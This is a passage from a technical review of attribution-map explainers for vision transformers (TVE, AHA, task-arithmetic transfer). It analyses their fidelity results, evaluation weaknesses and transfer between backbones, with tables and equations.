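Fine-tuning the backbone causes a milder form of the same problem. The explainer still predicts the vectors of the old backbone $G$, but the new head was trained on those of the fine-tuned backbone $G'$. The transfer rule therefore describes $H_t\circ G$ rather than the model in use, $H_t\circ G'$. If fine-tuning has moved the feature vectors only a little, the map may still be close to the correct one, but the identity behind the rule no longer holds exactly. The remedy is to train the explainer further on vectors from $G'$, which again requires images from the new task but not their labels.

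In the ICML version, Wang and colleagues also used an explainer pretrained on ViT-Base to explain the convolutional network ResNet-50. They don't say how they connected ResNet-50's head, which expects vectors of 2,048 numbers, to an explainer that outputs vectors of 768.

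## What tests of the shared-backbone explainer found

TVE's error bound doesn't guarantee accurate maps on a new task, so the case for the method depends on experiments. Wang and colleagues pretrained one explainer each for ViT-Base, Swin-Base and DeiT-Base, then used them without further training to explain classifiers for Cats-vs-dogs, Imagenette and CIFAR-10. In the main tests, each classifier had a linear head on a frozen backbone, and each map explained the classifier's predicted class.

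### Fidelity on three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared TVE with ViT Shapley and six methods that need no trained explainer: LIME, RISE, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLift, which passes contributions backward through the network. TVE beat most of them on both Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, averaged over all sparsities. LIME had a high Fidelity+ for DeiT-Base on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on Fidelity−.

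These results appear only as charts. The paper gives numbers for a narrower test, which compares TVE with a ViT Shapley explainer trained on ImageNet and with a version of TVE that uses a generic ImageNet head instead of the task's own. The table shows six of the nine combinations of backbone and dataset.

| Backbone, dataset | Fidelity+, ViT Shapley | Generic head | TVE | Fidelity−, ViT Shapley | Generic head | TVE |
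|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, Cats-vs-dogs | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.13 | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| ViT-Base, Imagenette | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.18 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.12 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 ± 0.17 | 0.39 ± 0.18 | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.36 ± 0.17 | 0.34 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.16 |
| Swin-Base, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.31 ± 0.14 | 0.28 ± 0.14 | 0.27 ± 0.13 | 0.24 ± 0.12 |
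| DeiT-Base, Imagenette | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| DeiT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 0.32 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |

Wang and colleagues don't define the ± values, but they are probably standard deviations across images. If so, the means could still be precise, because a standard deviation of 0.16 over 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.005. But that standard error doesn't include variation between pretraining runs, so an explainer trained from another random start might score differently.

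Comparing the two scores also shows whether a ranking is better than its reverse. Removing the top 30% of patches leaves the same image as keeping only the bottom 70%, so reversing a map's ranking swaps its Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, as long as the averages cover all sparsities. A map with equal scores is therefore no better than its reverse, and random maps have equal scores on average.

By this measure, the transferred ViT Shapley ranks patches about as well as chance. Its Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are equal for ViT-Base on Imagenette and on CIFAR-10, and over all nine combinations its Fidelity+ is on average 0.01 lower than its Fidelity−. TVE's Fidelity+ is higher than its Fidelity− in all nine, by 0.08 on average. TVE also beats ViT Shapley in all 18 comparisons, but a near-chance ranking is easy to beat.

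ViT Shapley wasn't designed for this use. Wang and colleagues themselves wrote in their 2023 preprint that it "cannot explain multiple tasks". A ViT Shapley explainer trained for Imagenette did well in Covert and colleagues' tests, but this comparison doesn't include one. The results confirm that an ordinary learned explainer doesn't transfer to a new label set, but they don't show that TVE is as good as an explainer trained for the task.

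### How much the task's own head contributes

If TVE's maps are specific to the task, they should get worse when a generic head replaces the right one. They do in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but most of the differences are only 0.01 to 0.03. Three comparisons are ties, all on Fidelity+: Swin-Base on Cats-vs-dogs (0.14) and on Imagenette (0.29), and DeiT-Base on Imagenette (0.33). The generic head does better in the other two, with a Fidelity+ of 0.32 against the right head's 0.30 for DeiT-Base on CIFAR-10, and a Fidelity− of 0.18 against 0.19 for ViT-Base on Imagenette.

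Fidelity+ exceeds Fidelity− by 0.05 on average with the generic head, compared with 0.08 with the task's own head, so about two thirds of TVE's advantage over a random ranking doesn't depend on the task's own head. Wang and colleagues take the generic head's scores as evidence that pretraining captures features that transfer across datasets. A simpler explanation is that most of these pictures show one main object, and any head that recognizes the object will rank its patches highly.

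The two heads nearly tie on Imagenette, which is unsurprising because all ten of its classes are also ImageNet classes, so the generic head is almost the right one. The best evidence for using the task's own head comes from Swin-Base on CIFAR-10. There, the maps from the task's own head score clearly better than their reverse (0.31 against 0.24), while those from the generic head do not (0.26 against 0.27). For DeiT-Base on CIFAR-10, however, the difference between the maps' score and their reverse's is 0.08 with either head.

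It is also unclear what the generic head's maps explain, because Wang and colleagues don't say how they matched its 1,000 outputs to the labels of the new tasks. The head has outputs for many dog breeds but none for "dog", so the researchers could have used the most probable breed or added up the probabilities of all breeds, and the two choices can produce different maps. CIFAR-10's "deer" has no exact counterpart in ImageNet. A poor match would make the generic head look worse and the task's own head look more important than it is.

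All three tasks involve identifying the object in the picture, so they can't show whether TVE adapts its maps to the task. Testing that would require two tasks that depend on different parts of the same images, such as recognizing a dog and telling outdoor from indoor scenes.

### Few samples and familiar images

The comparison with the untrained methods has a different weakness, which is that those methods were given too few masked copies of each image. Wang and colleagues used 25 for LIME and Kernel SHAP, following the defaults of a software package. Both methods fit a linear model, which here has 196 coefficients, one per patch. With only 25 predictions to fit, very different maps match the data equally well. Kernel SHAP needs over 100,000 masks to converge. RISE was given 50 masks but normally uses thousands.

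Even so, Wang and colleagues describe Kernel SHAP's Fidelity− as comparable to TVE's. With more masks, Kernel SHAP might well have overtaken TVE. They don't report a test with 392 masks, which would have been a natural choice because computing TVE's feature vectors exactly takes 392 backbone runs. They also don't report scores for maps made from those exact vectors, which would have shown how much faithfulness TVE loses by predicting the vectors instead of computing them.

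The gradient methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues switched off the step in which Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLift multiply their result by the difference between the image and the reference. Without this step, Integrated Gradients returns an average gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes. With it and a reference of zero, the method estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, which the Fidelity scores measure.

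The choice of tasks also favors TVE. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet, so the explainer's pretraining may have included the test photographs. ImageNet also contains many cats and dogs, and CIFAR-10 consists of common animals and vehicles, though in tiny pictures. These tasks suit the claim Wang and colleagues make, which is only that TVE works within the range of its pretraining images. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-Based Explanations* (Duan, 2024) found that earlier attempts at consistent evaluation did no better than baselines on more varied models and datasets, and called for tests on a broader range of both.

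### Fine-tuned backbones

TVE's transfer rule is exact only if the backbone stays frozen, and freezing can make the classifier less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained each classifier both ways:

| Backbone | Cats-vs-dogs, frozen / fine-tuned | Imagenette, frozen / fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, frozen / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 99.6% / 99.5% | 99.3% / 99.3% | 92.2% / 98.9% |
| Swin-Base | 99.6% / 99.7% | 99.8% / 99.7% | 97.0% / 98.6% |
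| DeiT-Base | 99.4% / 98.1% | 99.8% / 99.4% | 94.2% / 98.1% |

On Cats-vs-dogs and Imagenette, freezing the backbone barely reduces accuracy and sometimes improves it. On CIFAR-10, the frozen ViT-Base model makes about seven times as many errors as the fine-tuned one. A developer with a task like CIFAR-10 would want to fine-tune, and would then need to know whether the old explainer still works.

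Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base on Imagenette and on Cats-vs-dogs and compared three explainers. The first was the pretrained TVE explainer, unchanged. The second was the same explainer after one more training pass through the task's images, with feature vectors from the fine-tuned backbone as its new targets. The third started from random weights and also trained for one pass. They present the results as curves and describe the unchanged explainer as competitive with the further-trained one and much better than the one trained from scratch.

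The poor maps from the explainer trained from scratch don't show how good a native explainer could be, because a network this large can't learn much in one pass through the 25,000 training images of Cats-vs-dogs. That pass is about 98 steps at the batch size used for pretraining, while the pretrained explainer was trained for 200,000 steps.

The comparison with the further-trained explainer is more relevant, but its result has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have changed the backbone's feature vectors so little that the old explainer was still accurate, or it may have changed them a lot and one pass was too short for the explainer to adapt. Wang and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by measuring how far the vectors of masked images had moved and comparing that distance with the explainer's prediction error.

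The researchers also left out CIFAR-10, the dataset where fine-tuning changed accuracy the most. They conclude that one team can pretrain an explainer on a public backbone while others fine-tune the backbone independently. Their results support this only for two tasks that the original backbone could already solve almost perfectly.

### Speed, ablations and example maps

Wang and colleagues measured speed as the number of ImageNet images explained per unit of time, for several sizes of vision transformer and convolutional network. TVE was faster than every method they compared it with, and it slowed down least when they moved from ViT-Base to ViT-Large. Most of TVE's computation happens in its explainer, which stays the same size when the target model is larger. The low sample counts made LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE faster than they would be in normal use, so TVE's speed advantage over them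 would be larger if they used enough samples. The measurements exclude pretraining time.

In an ablation averaged over the three datasets, TVE scored better than both a version whose explainer had random weights and the generic-head version. Random weights produce essentially arbitrary feature vectors, so beating them shows that the explainer learned something useful, but not that predicting feature vectors is a better training goal than any other. Wang and colleagues don't report Fidelity scores for other neighborhood sizes or for more than two backgrounds, although these design choices are the most open to question.

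The paper also uses example maps to argue that different architectures rely on different parts of an image. In one picture of a ship, the maps for Swin-Base and DeiT-Base highlight the bow, while the map for ViT-Base includes the keel. But each backbone has its own explainer, so the maps could differ because the explainers make different errors. Masking the bow and the keel in turn and rerunning the three classifiers would show whether they rely on different parts of this picture.

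### The 2026 re-evaluation

Another group tested TVE on a wider range of images. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) presents a competing method, and its version for the 2026 NeurIPS conference includes TVE as a comparison. The group used TVE's public code and pretrained weights, which consist of two ViT-Base networks with 244.9 million parameters in total. For each of ten datasets, they trained a linear head (a "linear probe") on TVE's frozen backbone and compared TVE's maps for the resulting model with random maps.

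Yoshikawa and colleagues define Fidelity− as the drop in probability when the lowest-ranked patches are removed. They average both Fidelity scores over removals of 10% to 50%, so the values can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' scores. The table also gives the accuracy of each linear head and of Yoshikawa and colleagues' classifier, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text.

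| Dataset | Accuracy, frozen backbone | Accuracy, fine-tuned CLIP | Fidelity+, TVE / random | Insertion, TVE / random | Fidelity−, TVE / random | Deletion, TVE / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (car models) | 37.9% | 72.9% | 0.228 / 0.162 | 0.192 / 0.143 | 0.111 / 0.163 | 0.114 / 0.151 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 97.6% | 0.272 / 0.154 | 0.652 / 0.564 | 0.098 / 0.166 | 0.506 / 0.591 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 79.1% | 87.7% | 0.328 / 0.226 | 0.443 / 0.366 | 0.161 / 0.221 | 0.318 / 0.381 |
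| DTD (textures) | 68.6% | 77.8% | 0.129 / 0.113 | 0.610 / 0.563 | 0.098 / 0.109 | 0.569 / 0.580 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 95.4% | 98.6% | 0.148 / 0.111 | 0.651 / 0.613 | 0.085 / 0.110 | 0.613 / 0.627 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 64.3% | 98.9% | 0.422 / 0.200 | 0.493 / 0.407 | 0.142 / 0.202 | 0.262 / 0.421 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9% | 89.5% | 0.613 / 0.402 | 0.428 / 0.421 | 0.460 / 0.394 | 0.273 / 0.429 |
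| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 86.7% | 95.7% | 0.227 / 0.139 | 0.587 / 0.536 | 0.107 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.554 |
| STL-10 (common objects) | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0.072 / 0.032 | 0.784 / 0.736 | 0.032 / 0.035 | 0.718 / 0.761 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.5% | 97.4% | 0.201 / 0.116 | 0.311 / 0.318 | 0.137 / 0.113 | 0.268 / 0.323 |

TVE beat the random map in 37 of 40 comparisons, including all four on traffic signs and satellite images, which look very different from most ImageNet photographs. These results are better evidence of transfer to new kinds of images than Wang and colleagues' own three tasks provide. The three comparisons it lost were all on digit datasets. On MNIST, removing the patches that TVE ranked lowest lowered the probability more than removing random ones (0.460 against 0.394), so TVE had ranked some important patches near the bottom. It still identified the top patches well, with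 a Fidelity+ of 0.613 against 0.402.

A random map is a weak baseline, and some margins are small, such as 0.569 against 0.580 for deletion on textures. Yoshikawa and colleagues ran this test mainly to check that their installation of TVE worked. They didn't apply Kernel SHAP or another method to the same linear heads, so the scores don't show how TVE compares with alternatives.

The linear heads had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 91.4% for fine-tuned CLIP. TVE doesn't change the heads' predictions, so this 13.5-point gap doesn't reflect errors in its explanations. The two classifiers have different backbones, and only CLIP's was fine-tuned for each task. Explaining the CLIP classifier with TVE would have required pretraining a new explainer on CLIP's backbone, which Yoshikawa and colleagues didn't do.

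Training the heads with a different optimizer changed the average accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which suggests that poor training wasn't to blame for the low accuracy. Pixel normalization mattered more. TVE's explainer and backbone share one input, which the standard setup normalizes for the explainer. Normalizing it for the backbone instead raised the average to 81.7%, still 9.7 points below CLIP.

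Most of the 13.5-point gap comes from Cars, GTSRB and SVHN, where the linear heads were 35 to 41 points less accurate than CLIP. On the other seven datasets, the average gap was 3.5 points, and the linear heads were more accurate than CLIP on MNIST and STL-10. The accuracy lost by freezing TVE's backbone therefore depends heavily on the task. Few developers would accept 56.5% accuracy on SVHN's house numbers in exchange for ready-made explanations.

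In their re-evaluation, Yoshikawa and colleagues also report that TVE's public code calculates the version of the score that subtracts logits, not log probabilities, so the maps ignore the competing classes and the published error bound doesn't apply to the maps. If Wang and colleagues used the same code for their experiments, this also applies to their reported scores.

Yoshikawa and colleagues found that TVE took 7.2 milliseconds per image to produce both the prediction and the map. Kernel SHAP with 500 masks took 257 milliseconds on their CLIP classifier, though that model has only 49 patches and the program processed images one at a time. Neither group included LeGrad, which needs no pretraining and was about as fast as TVE in Schinagl and colleagues' tests.

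## Reusing an explainer trained for another architecture

TVE's explainer predicts the feature vectors of one backbone, so a different backbone needs a different explainer. Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), which Schinagl and colleagues published in April 2026, doesn't use the target model's feature vectors. Its explainer takes an image and a class and returns one score per pixel, so a developer can apply it to any classifier with the same classes, whatever its patch size, and always get an attribution map. To test whether the map describes the new classifier, Schinagl and colleagues swapped explainers between two vision transformers.

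### How AHA computes a map

AHA's frozen encoder is DINOv3, a large vision transformer that Meta pretrained without class labels. The decoder takes DINOv3's patch features from four depths, with 1,024 numbers per patch at each depth. It appends the learned vector for the requested class to each patch's features and compresses the result to 256 numbers. It then merges the four sets of features while enlarging them to the image's resolution.

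The encoder has no connection to the target model, so only the decoder and the class vectors can store what AHA learns about that model. Fine object boundaries in an AHA map can come from DINOv3's features, so a sharp outline is not evidence that the target model relies on that outline.

### Why the sorting must be soft

AHA learns by improving its own deletion and insertion scores, which depend on sorting the patches. In the earlier four-patch image, suppose the explainer gives A a score of 0.70 and B a score of 0.60. Raising B's score to 0.69 changes neither the order of the patches nor any of the masked images, so the deletion score stays the same. At 0.71 the order flips and the deletion score jumps. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so training has no signal about which scores to raise or lower.

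AHA therefore replaces the exact order with an approximate one that changes smoothly with the scores. The technique comes from Mena, Belanger and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks*. At each training step, AHA does the following:

1. It lays a grid over the map and averages the pixel scores in each cell, which gives $K$ region scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$.
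2. It compares every region score with $K$ evenly spaced targets, one per rank, from $p_1 = 1$ for the first rank down to $p_K = 1/K$ for the last. The entry for region $i$ and rank $j$ is $C_{ij} = -(r_i - p_j)^2$.
3. It adds random noise $\Gamma_{ij}$, so that training tries out different orders, and divides by a temperature $\tau$ to get $(C_{ij}+\Gamma_{ij})/\tau$.
4. It applies the exponential function to every entry and then divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum, 30 times over. In the resulting matrix $P$, all rows and columns sum to approximately one, and $P_{ij}$ is the degree to which region $i$ holds rank $j$.
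5. It adds up the first $k$ ranks to get a soft mask for the top $k$ regions:

$$m_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}.$$

With only two regions and no noise, the result has a simple form. The higher-scored region holds first rank to the degree

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)/(2\tau)}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, a score difference of 1 gives $q = 0.62$. The first deletion image then fades 62% of the first region and 38% of the second into the reference image. A small change in either score slightly changes these percentages and therefore the class probability, so the gradient is no longer zero.

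Mena and colleagues proved that the soft matrix approaches the exact order as the temperature goes to zero, but warn against setting it too low, because the gradient then vanishes again. In the two-region case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.05 shrinks the gradient of $q$ from 0.12 to 0.0005. If the temperature is too high, the mask fades all regions about equally, so the order hardly matters.

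AHA is fairly insensitive to the temperature, probably because the explainer can sharpen its masks by spreading its scores further apart. Expanding the square gives $C_{ij} = -r_i^2 - p_j^2 + 2r_ip_j$. The first term is the same along each row and the second along each column, so the repeated division cancels both, leaving only $2r_ip_j/\tau$. Doubling all the scores therefore has the same effect as halving the temperature, apart from the noise. When Schinagl and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2, the difference between insertion and deletion stayed between 0.703 and 0.715.

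### The loss and test-time refinement

The soft masks take the place of the exact ones in the deletion and insertion formulas, which gives the training loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \text{Deletion}_{\text{soft}} - \text{Insertion}_{\text{soft}} + \lambda R.$$

The last term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.0025$, penalizes isolated peaks by comparing the map with a smoothed copy of itself. The gradient passes from the class probability back through the target model to the masked images, then to the scores and the decoder. Training therefore requires the target model's weights, not just its outputs.

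Ranking single pixels would also let the explainer exploit quirks of the classifier, such as scattered dots that disrupt a prediction without covering anything important. Averaging over regions makes this harder, and so does using a grid that shifts position and varies randomly in size from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 cells. The grid is used only during training, and the finished explainer still scores every pixel.

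Test-time refinement applies the same loss to the single image being explained. It takes a few gradient steps on the decoder, without the random noise, and then computes the final map. Because the loss includes the target model, a developer can swap in a new model and adapt an old explainer to it, one image at a time.

### Results on its own target model

Schinagl and colleagues first tested AHA as a native explainer for ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16), using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows results for the predicted class, averaged over black, mean-colored and blurred reference images.

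| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion − deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.006 |

Among the methods without refinement, AHA has the best deletion score, but TIS does better on insertion and on the difference between the two. After three refinement steps, AHA leads on all three scores in about half of TIS's running time, and further steps improve the scores little.

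The training method can also be used on convolutional networks. On one such network, ConvNeXt Small, a native AHA explainer had a lower (better) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.174 against 0.275, but a worse insertion score, 0.591 against 0.627.

### MDA and magnitude-aligned scores

MDA is the comparison method in the transfer test. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) introduced MDA, which builds attribution maps from the deletion and insertion scores that researchers use to judge them. MDA has no explainer to train. For each image, it starts from a blurred copy and repeatedly restores the patch that raises the class probability most, until the probability reaches 90% of its original value. On ViT-B/16, this takes 48 of the 196 patches on average. To rank the rest, MDA starts from a black image and repeatedly adds the patch that leaves the probability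 lowest, then reverses that order.

Trying every remaining patch at every step would take 19,306 runs of the model. MDA uses an attribution map that takes less compute to choose 28 candidates per step, which cuts this to about 5,100 runs. It is still far slower than the other methods. Because insertion determines the top patches, MDA's deletion score is worse, and on Walker and colleagues' own test TIS did better on deletion (0.196 against MDA's 0.232).

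MDA then assigns each patch a magnitude, since its other target is magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), a test that Walker introduced with other coauthors in 2024. Unlike deletion and insertion, MAS also checks whether the sizes of the scores fit the model's response. If $v_k$ is the class probability after inserting the top $k$ patches and $D_k$ is their share of the map's total score, the MAS version of insertion is

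$$\text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \operatorname{mean}_k\bigl(v_k - |v_k - D_k|\bigr).$$

For deletion, $D_k$ is the share still remaining, and the test adds the mismatch as a penalty instead of subtracting it.

In the four-patch image, inserting A, B, C and D in turn gave probabilities of 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The insertion score was 0.79. A map that assigns 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its total to A, B, C and D has a MAS insertion score of 0.70. A map with the same ranking but nearly equal shares of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% has a score of 0.60.

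### Swapping explainers between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32

Schinagl and colleagues tested transfer by applying the explainer trained for ViT-B/32, which has 32-pixel patches, to ViT-B/16, and vice versa. MDA has no explainer, so they computed its map on one model and scored it on the other.

The table shows the difference between insertion and deletion scores for the ordinary and MAS versions. The last column subtracts the MAS difference from the ordinary one to give the total penalty for badly fitting magnitudes.

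| Target model | Method | Made for | Insertion − deletion | MAS version | Magnitude penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | MDA | ViT-B/16 | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.127 |
| ViT-B/16 | MDA | ViT-B/32 | 0.473 | 0.336 | 0.137 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.471 | 0.244 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | ViT-B/32 | 0.650 | 0.417 | 0.233 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, three refinement steps | ViT-B/32 | 0.739 | 0.427 | 0.312 |
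| ViT-B/32 | MDA | ViT-B/32 | 0.708 | 0.616 | 0.092 |
| ViT-B/32 | MDA | ViT-B/16 | 0.612 | 0.509 | 0.103 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA | ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.589 | 0.134 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA | ViT-B/16 | 0.683 | 0.544 | 0.139 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA, three refinement steps | ViT-B/16 | 0.737 | 0.590 | 0.147 |

The native AHA score on ViT-B/16 is 0.715 here and 0.473 in the earlier table because the tests differ. The transfer test follows Walker and colleagues' protocol, which uses a blurred reference for insertion and a black one for deletion. It probably also uses their 5,000 high-confidence images, five per class, because the native scores match those that Schinagl and colleagues report for that set.

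Swapping the explainers lowered AHA's score by 9% on ViT-B/16 and 5.5% on ViT-B/32, and MDA's by 24% and 14%. MDA's larger loss is partly due to resolution, because its map for ViT-B/32 has only 49 values, too few to rank the 196 patches of ViT-B/16 individually, whereas AHA always scores pixels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AHA's explanations are less specific to one model than MDA's.

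The transferred explainer scores 0.650, higher than methods that had full access to ViT-B/16, including MDA (0.624) and TIS (0.565). AHA's finer maps again have an advantage, because the test removes 224 pixels at a time, fewer than the 256 in one 16×16 patch. The high score also suggests that the two models mostly depend on the same parts of these pictures. Schinagl and colleagues expected transfer to work for this reason, arguing that models that classify an image correctly tend to rely on similar evidence from the object. If so, most of the native explainer's score also reflects evidence common to both models rather than anything peculiar to ViT-B/16. Scoring the object's true outline in the same test would show how much any explainer adds beyond that outline.

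### What refinement recovers

After three refinement steps, the transferred explainer scores 0.739 on ViT-B/16, more than the unrefined native explainer's 0.715. With refinement, the native explainer reaches 0.756. Refining both explainers shrinks the native one's lead from 0.065 to 0.017. Schinagl and colleagues don't report a refined native score for ViT-B/32 under this protocol.

The MAS scores recover fully on ViT-B/32, from 0.544 to 0.590, but hardly at all on ViT-B/16, from 0.417 to 0.427. On ViT-B/16, refinement improved the ranking, raising the ordinary difference by 0.089, but the magnitudes fit worse, and a 0.079 rise in the magnitude penalty offset most of the gain. The magnitudes can get worse because the refinement loss has no term that ties a region's score to its share of the model's response. This doesn't explain why they got so much worse on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32, where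 the penalty rose by only 0.008. A developer who needs only a ranking can ignore the problem, but it affects heat maps because they display magnitudes.

Refinement also makes every map slower to produce. Even so, on ViT-B/16, training a native explainer saves time only after about 30,000 maps. For smaller jobs on a related model, refining the old explainer is faster overall.

The evidence for this is narrow. Both models have the ViT-Base layout and differ in patch size, so the test barely changes the architecture. Schinagl and colleagues had a trained explainer for ConvNeXt Small but do not report any transfer between it and the transformers. Duan found that rankings of attribution methods were very consistent between checkpoints of one training run, so a good result for two similar models may not extend to more varied ones.

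All the images came from ImageNet, and both models used the same 1,000 classes, so no class vectors were missing. The test also excluded misclassified images, where two models are more likely to rely on different evidence and where a developer often most needs an explanation. Schinagl and colleagues conclude that a transferred explainer substantially reduces the need for full retraining, but the first limitation they list is retraining for each new target model.

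### The white circle on the sunglasses

In one experiment, Schinagl and colleagues made the old and new models rely on different evidence. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for one pass after adding a small white circle to every training image of the class "sunglasses". They chose this class because the original model often got it wrong, so the new model could gain much from using the circle. The fine-tuned model reached 100% accuracy on sunglasses images with the circle.

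Schinagl and colleagues then explained the fine-tuned model with the AHA explainer for the original ViT-B/16, whose training images contained no such circles. Without refinement, the map highlighted generic features of the class. They then ran one to five refinement steps with the fine-tuned model in the loss, and each step shifted the map further toward the circle.

When a soft deletion mask covers part of the circle, the fine-tuned model's probability for "sunglasses" drops, and the gradient of the loss raises the circle's score. The original model would not have produced a gradient that raises this score.

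The unrefined map could not reflect the change because AHA's explainer, like those of FastSHAP and ViT Shapley, receives only an image and a class. It therefore returned the same map for the fine-tuned model as for the original. This failure is hard to notice because a map that highlights the sunglasses in a picture of sunglasses looks right.

A transferred explainer without access to the new model can be accurate on most images simply because the two models agree on them, which may help explain the small average losses in the swap test. It fails where the models differ, and a developer who retrains a model and then examines its explanations usually wants to know about those differences. Schinagl and colleagues suggest refinement for proprietary models whose training data is unavailable, but refinement needs gradients from the new model and therefore access to its weights.

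The experiment also provides only example maps, with no count of how often the circle became the top-ranked region. Schinagl and colleagues don't give a rule for when to stop refining. The map changes gradually, so someone who takes one step might see a mixture of sunglasses and circle and not know which one the model's prediction depends on. A large change under refinement is a reason to distrust the original map, but refinement changes native maps too.

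### Trained on its own test

One objection to AHA's high scores is that its training loss consists of the same scores researchers then use to judge it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) optimizes an evaluation curve in a similar way, mainly for language models. It reports a good score on a picture of a dog and a cat with ViT-B/16, but concludes only that the result "merely validates that our algorithm transfers to Vision Transformers". By that standard, AHA's lead on deletion shows that the optimization worked, but is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful.

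*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, treating insertion and deletion as the practical test of whether a model relies on a region. On this view, a method that searches for the regions with the strongest effect on the output is searching for the right regions.

AHA was tested on images it wasn't trained on, so its scores aren't memorized, and masking the regions it ranks highly does lower the class probability. It is still unclear whether those regions matter only under the kind of masking used in the loss. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared attribution methods on a vision transformer using nine reference images and found that deletion rankings depended too much on the reference to be reliable. Insertion was somewhat more stable. AHA beats TIS on deletion with all three of Schinagl and colleagues'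 reference images, but only by 0.001 with black and less than 0.001 with the mean color, compared with 0.010 with the blurred image.

The objection applies more strongly to refinement, which optimizes the scores on the same image and model that the test uses, so it is unsurprising that the refined explainer beats the unrefined native one. The drop from 0.715 to 0.650 is more informative, because both explainers had the same kind of training but learned from different models.

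Schinagl and colleagues answer the objection with three further tests. The first is ROAD, a removal test that fills the gaps with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels. On ViT-B/16, AHA scored 0.555, TIS 0.543 and MDA 0.498. This shows that AHA's maps don't depend entirely on the fillers in its loss, but ROAD is still close to the training objective because it also removes regions in ranked order.

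MAS is not independent either, since it contains the insertion and deletion curves. AHA scored 0.471, far above TIS at 0.230 and slightly below MDA at 0.497, which was optimized for MAS. The magnitude penalties are a cleaner comparison because they remove the effect of the ranking. AHA's penalty is 0.244, against 0.335 for TIS and 0.127 for MDA, so AHA's magnitudes fit the model better than those of TIS, although AHA was not trained directly for this.

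The third test compares the maps with hand-drawn object outlines on ViT-B/32. AHA's overlap with the outlines was 0.667, between TIS at 0.586 and MDA at 0.702. Schinagl and colleagues take this as confirmation that the maps aren't an artifact of the training loss. But overlap with an object's outline measures plausibility, and much of that overlap may come from AHA's encoder. The unrefined sunglasses map could also score well on this test while missing the circle entirely.

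TIS scores better than AHA and refined AHA on two measures in the main ImageNet results, which Schinagl and colleagues don't use in their reply. Both measures multiply the image by the map, which darkens low-scored areas, and then rerun the model. The predicted class's probability fell by 11.2% on average with TIS, by 15.9% with AHA and by 12.5% with refined AHA. It rose in 46% of images with TIS, in 37% with AHA and in 42% with refined AHA. These measures favor broad maps, since a map with the maximum score everywhere would leave the image unchanged and cause no drop. They therefore don't prove that AHA is worse.

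The white circle example is better evidence against the objection than any of these scores. Schinagl and colleagues knew in advance what the fine-tuned model had learned to use, and optimizing deletion and insertion produced a map that highlighted it. The example is still only an illustration, and a measurement would require counting how often this happens over many images and with less conspicuous shortcuts.

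## Transferring explanation ability by adding weights

Yoshikawa and colleagues build the explainer into the classifier, whereas TVE and AHA are separate networks. They train one classifier to output attribution maps along with its predictions, isolate the change in weights that gave it this ability, which they call an explainability vector, and add that vector to other classifiers. Adding it takes less than a second and requires no further training.

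### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the underlying technique. All the weights of a network, listed in a fixed order, form one long vector. If fine-tuning on task $t$ moves the weights from $\theta_{\text{base}}$ to $\theta_t$, the task vector is the difference

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

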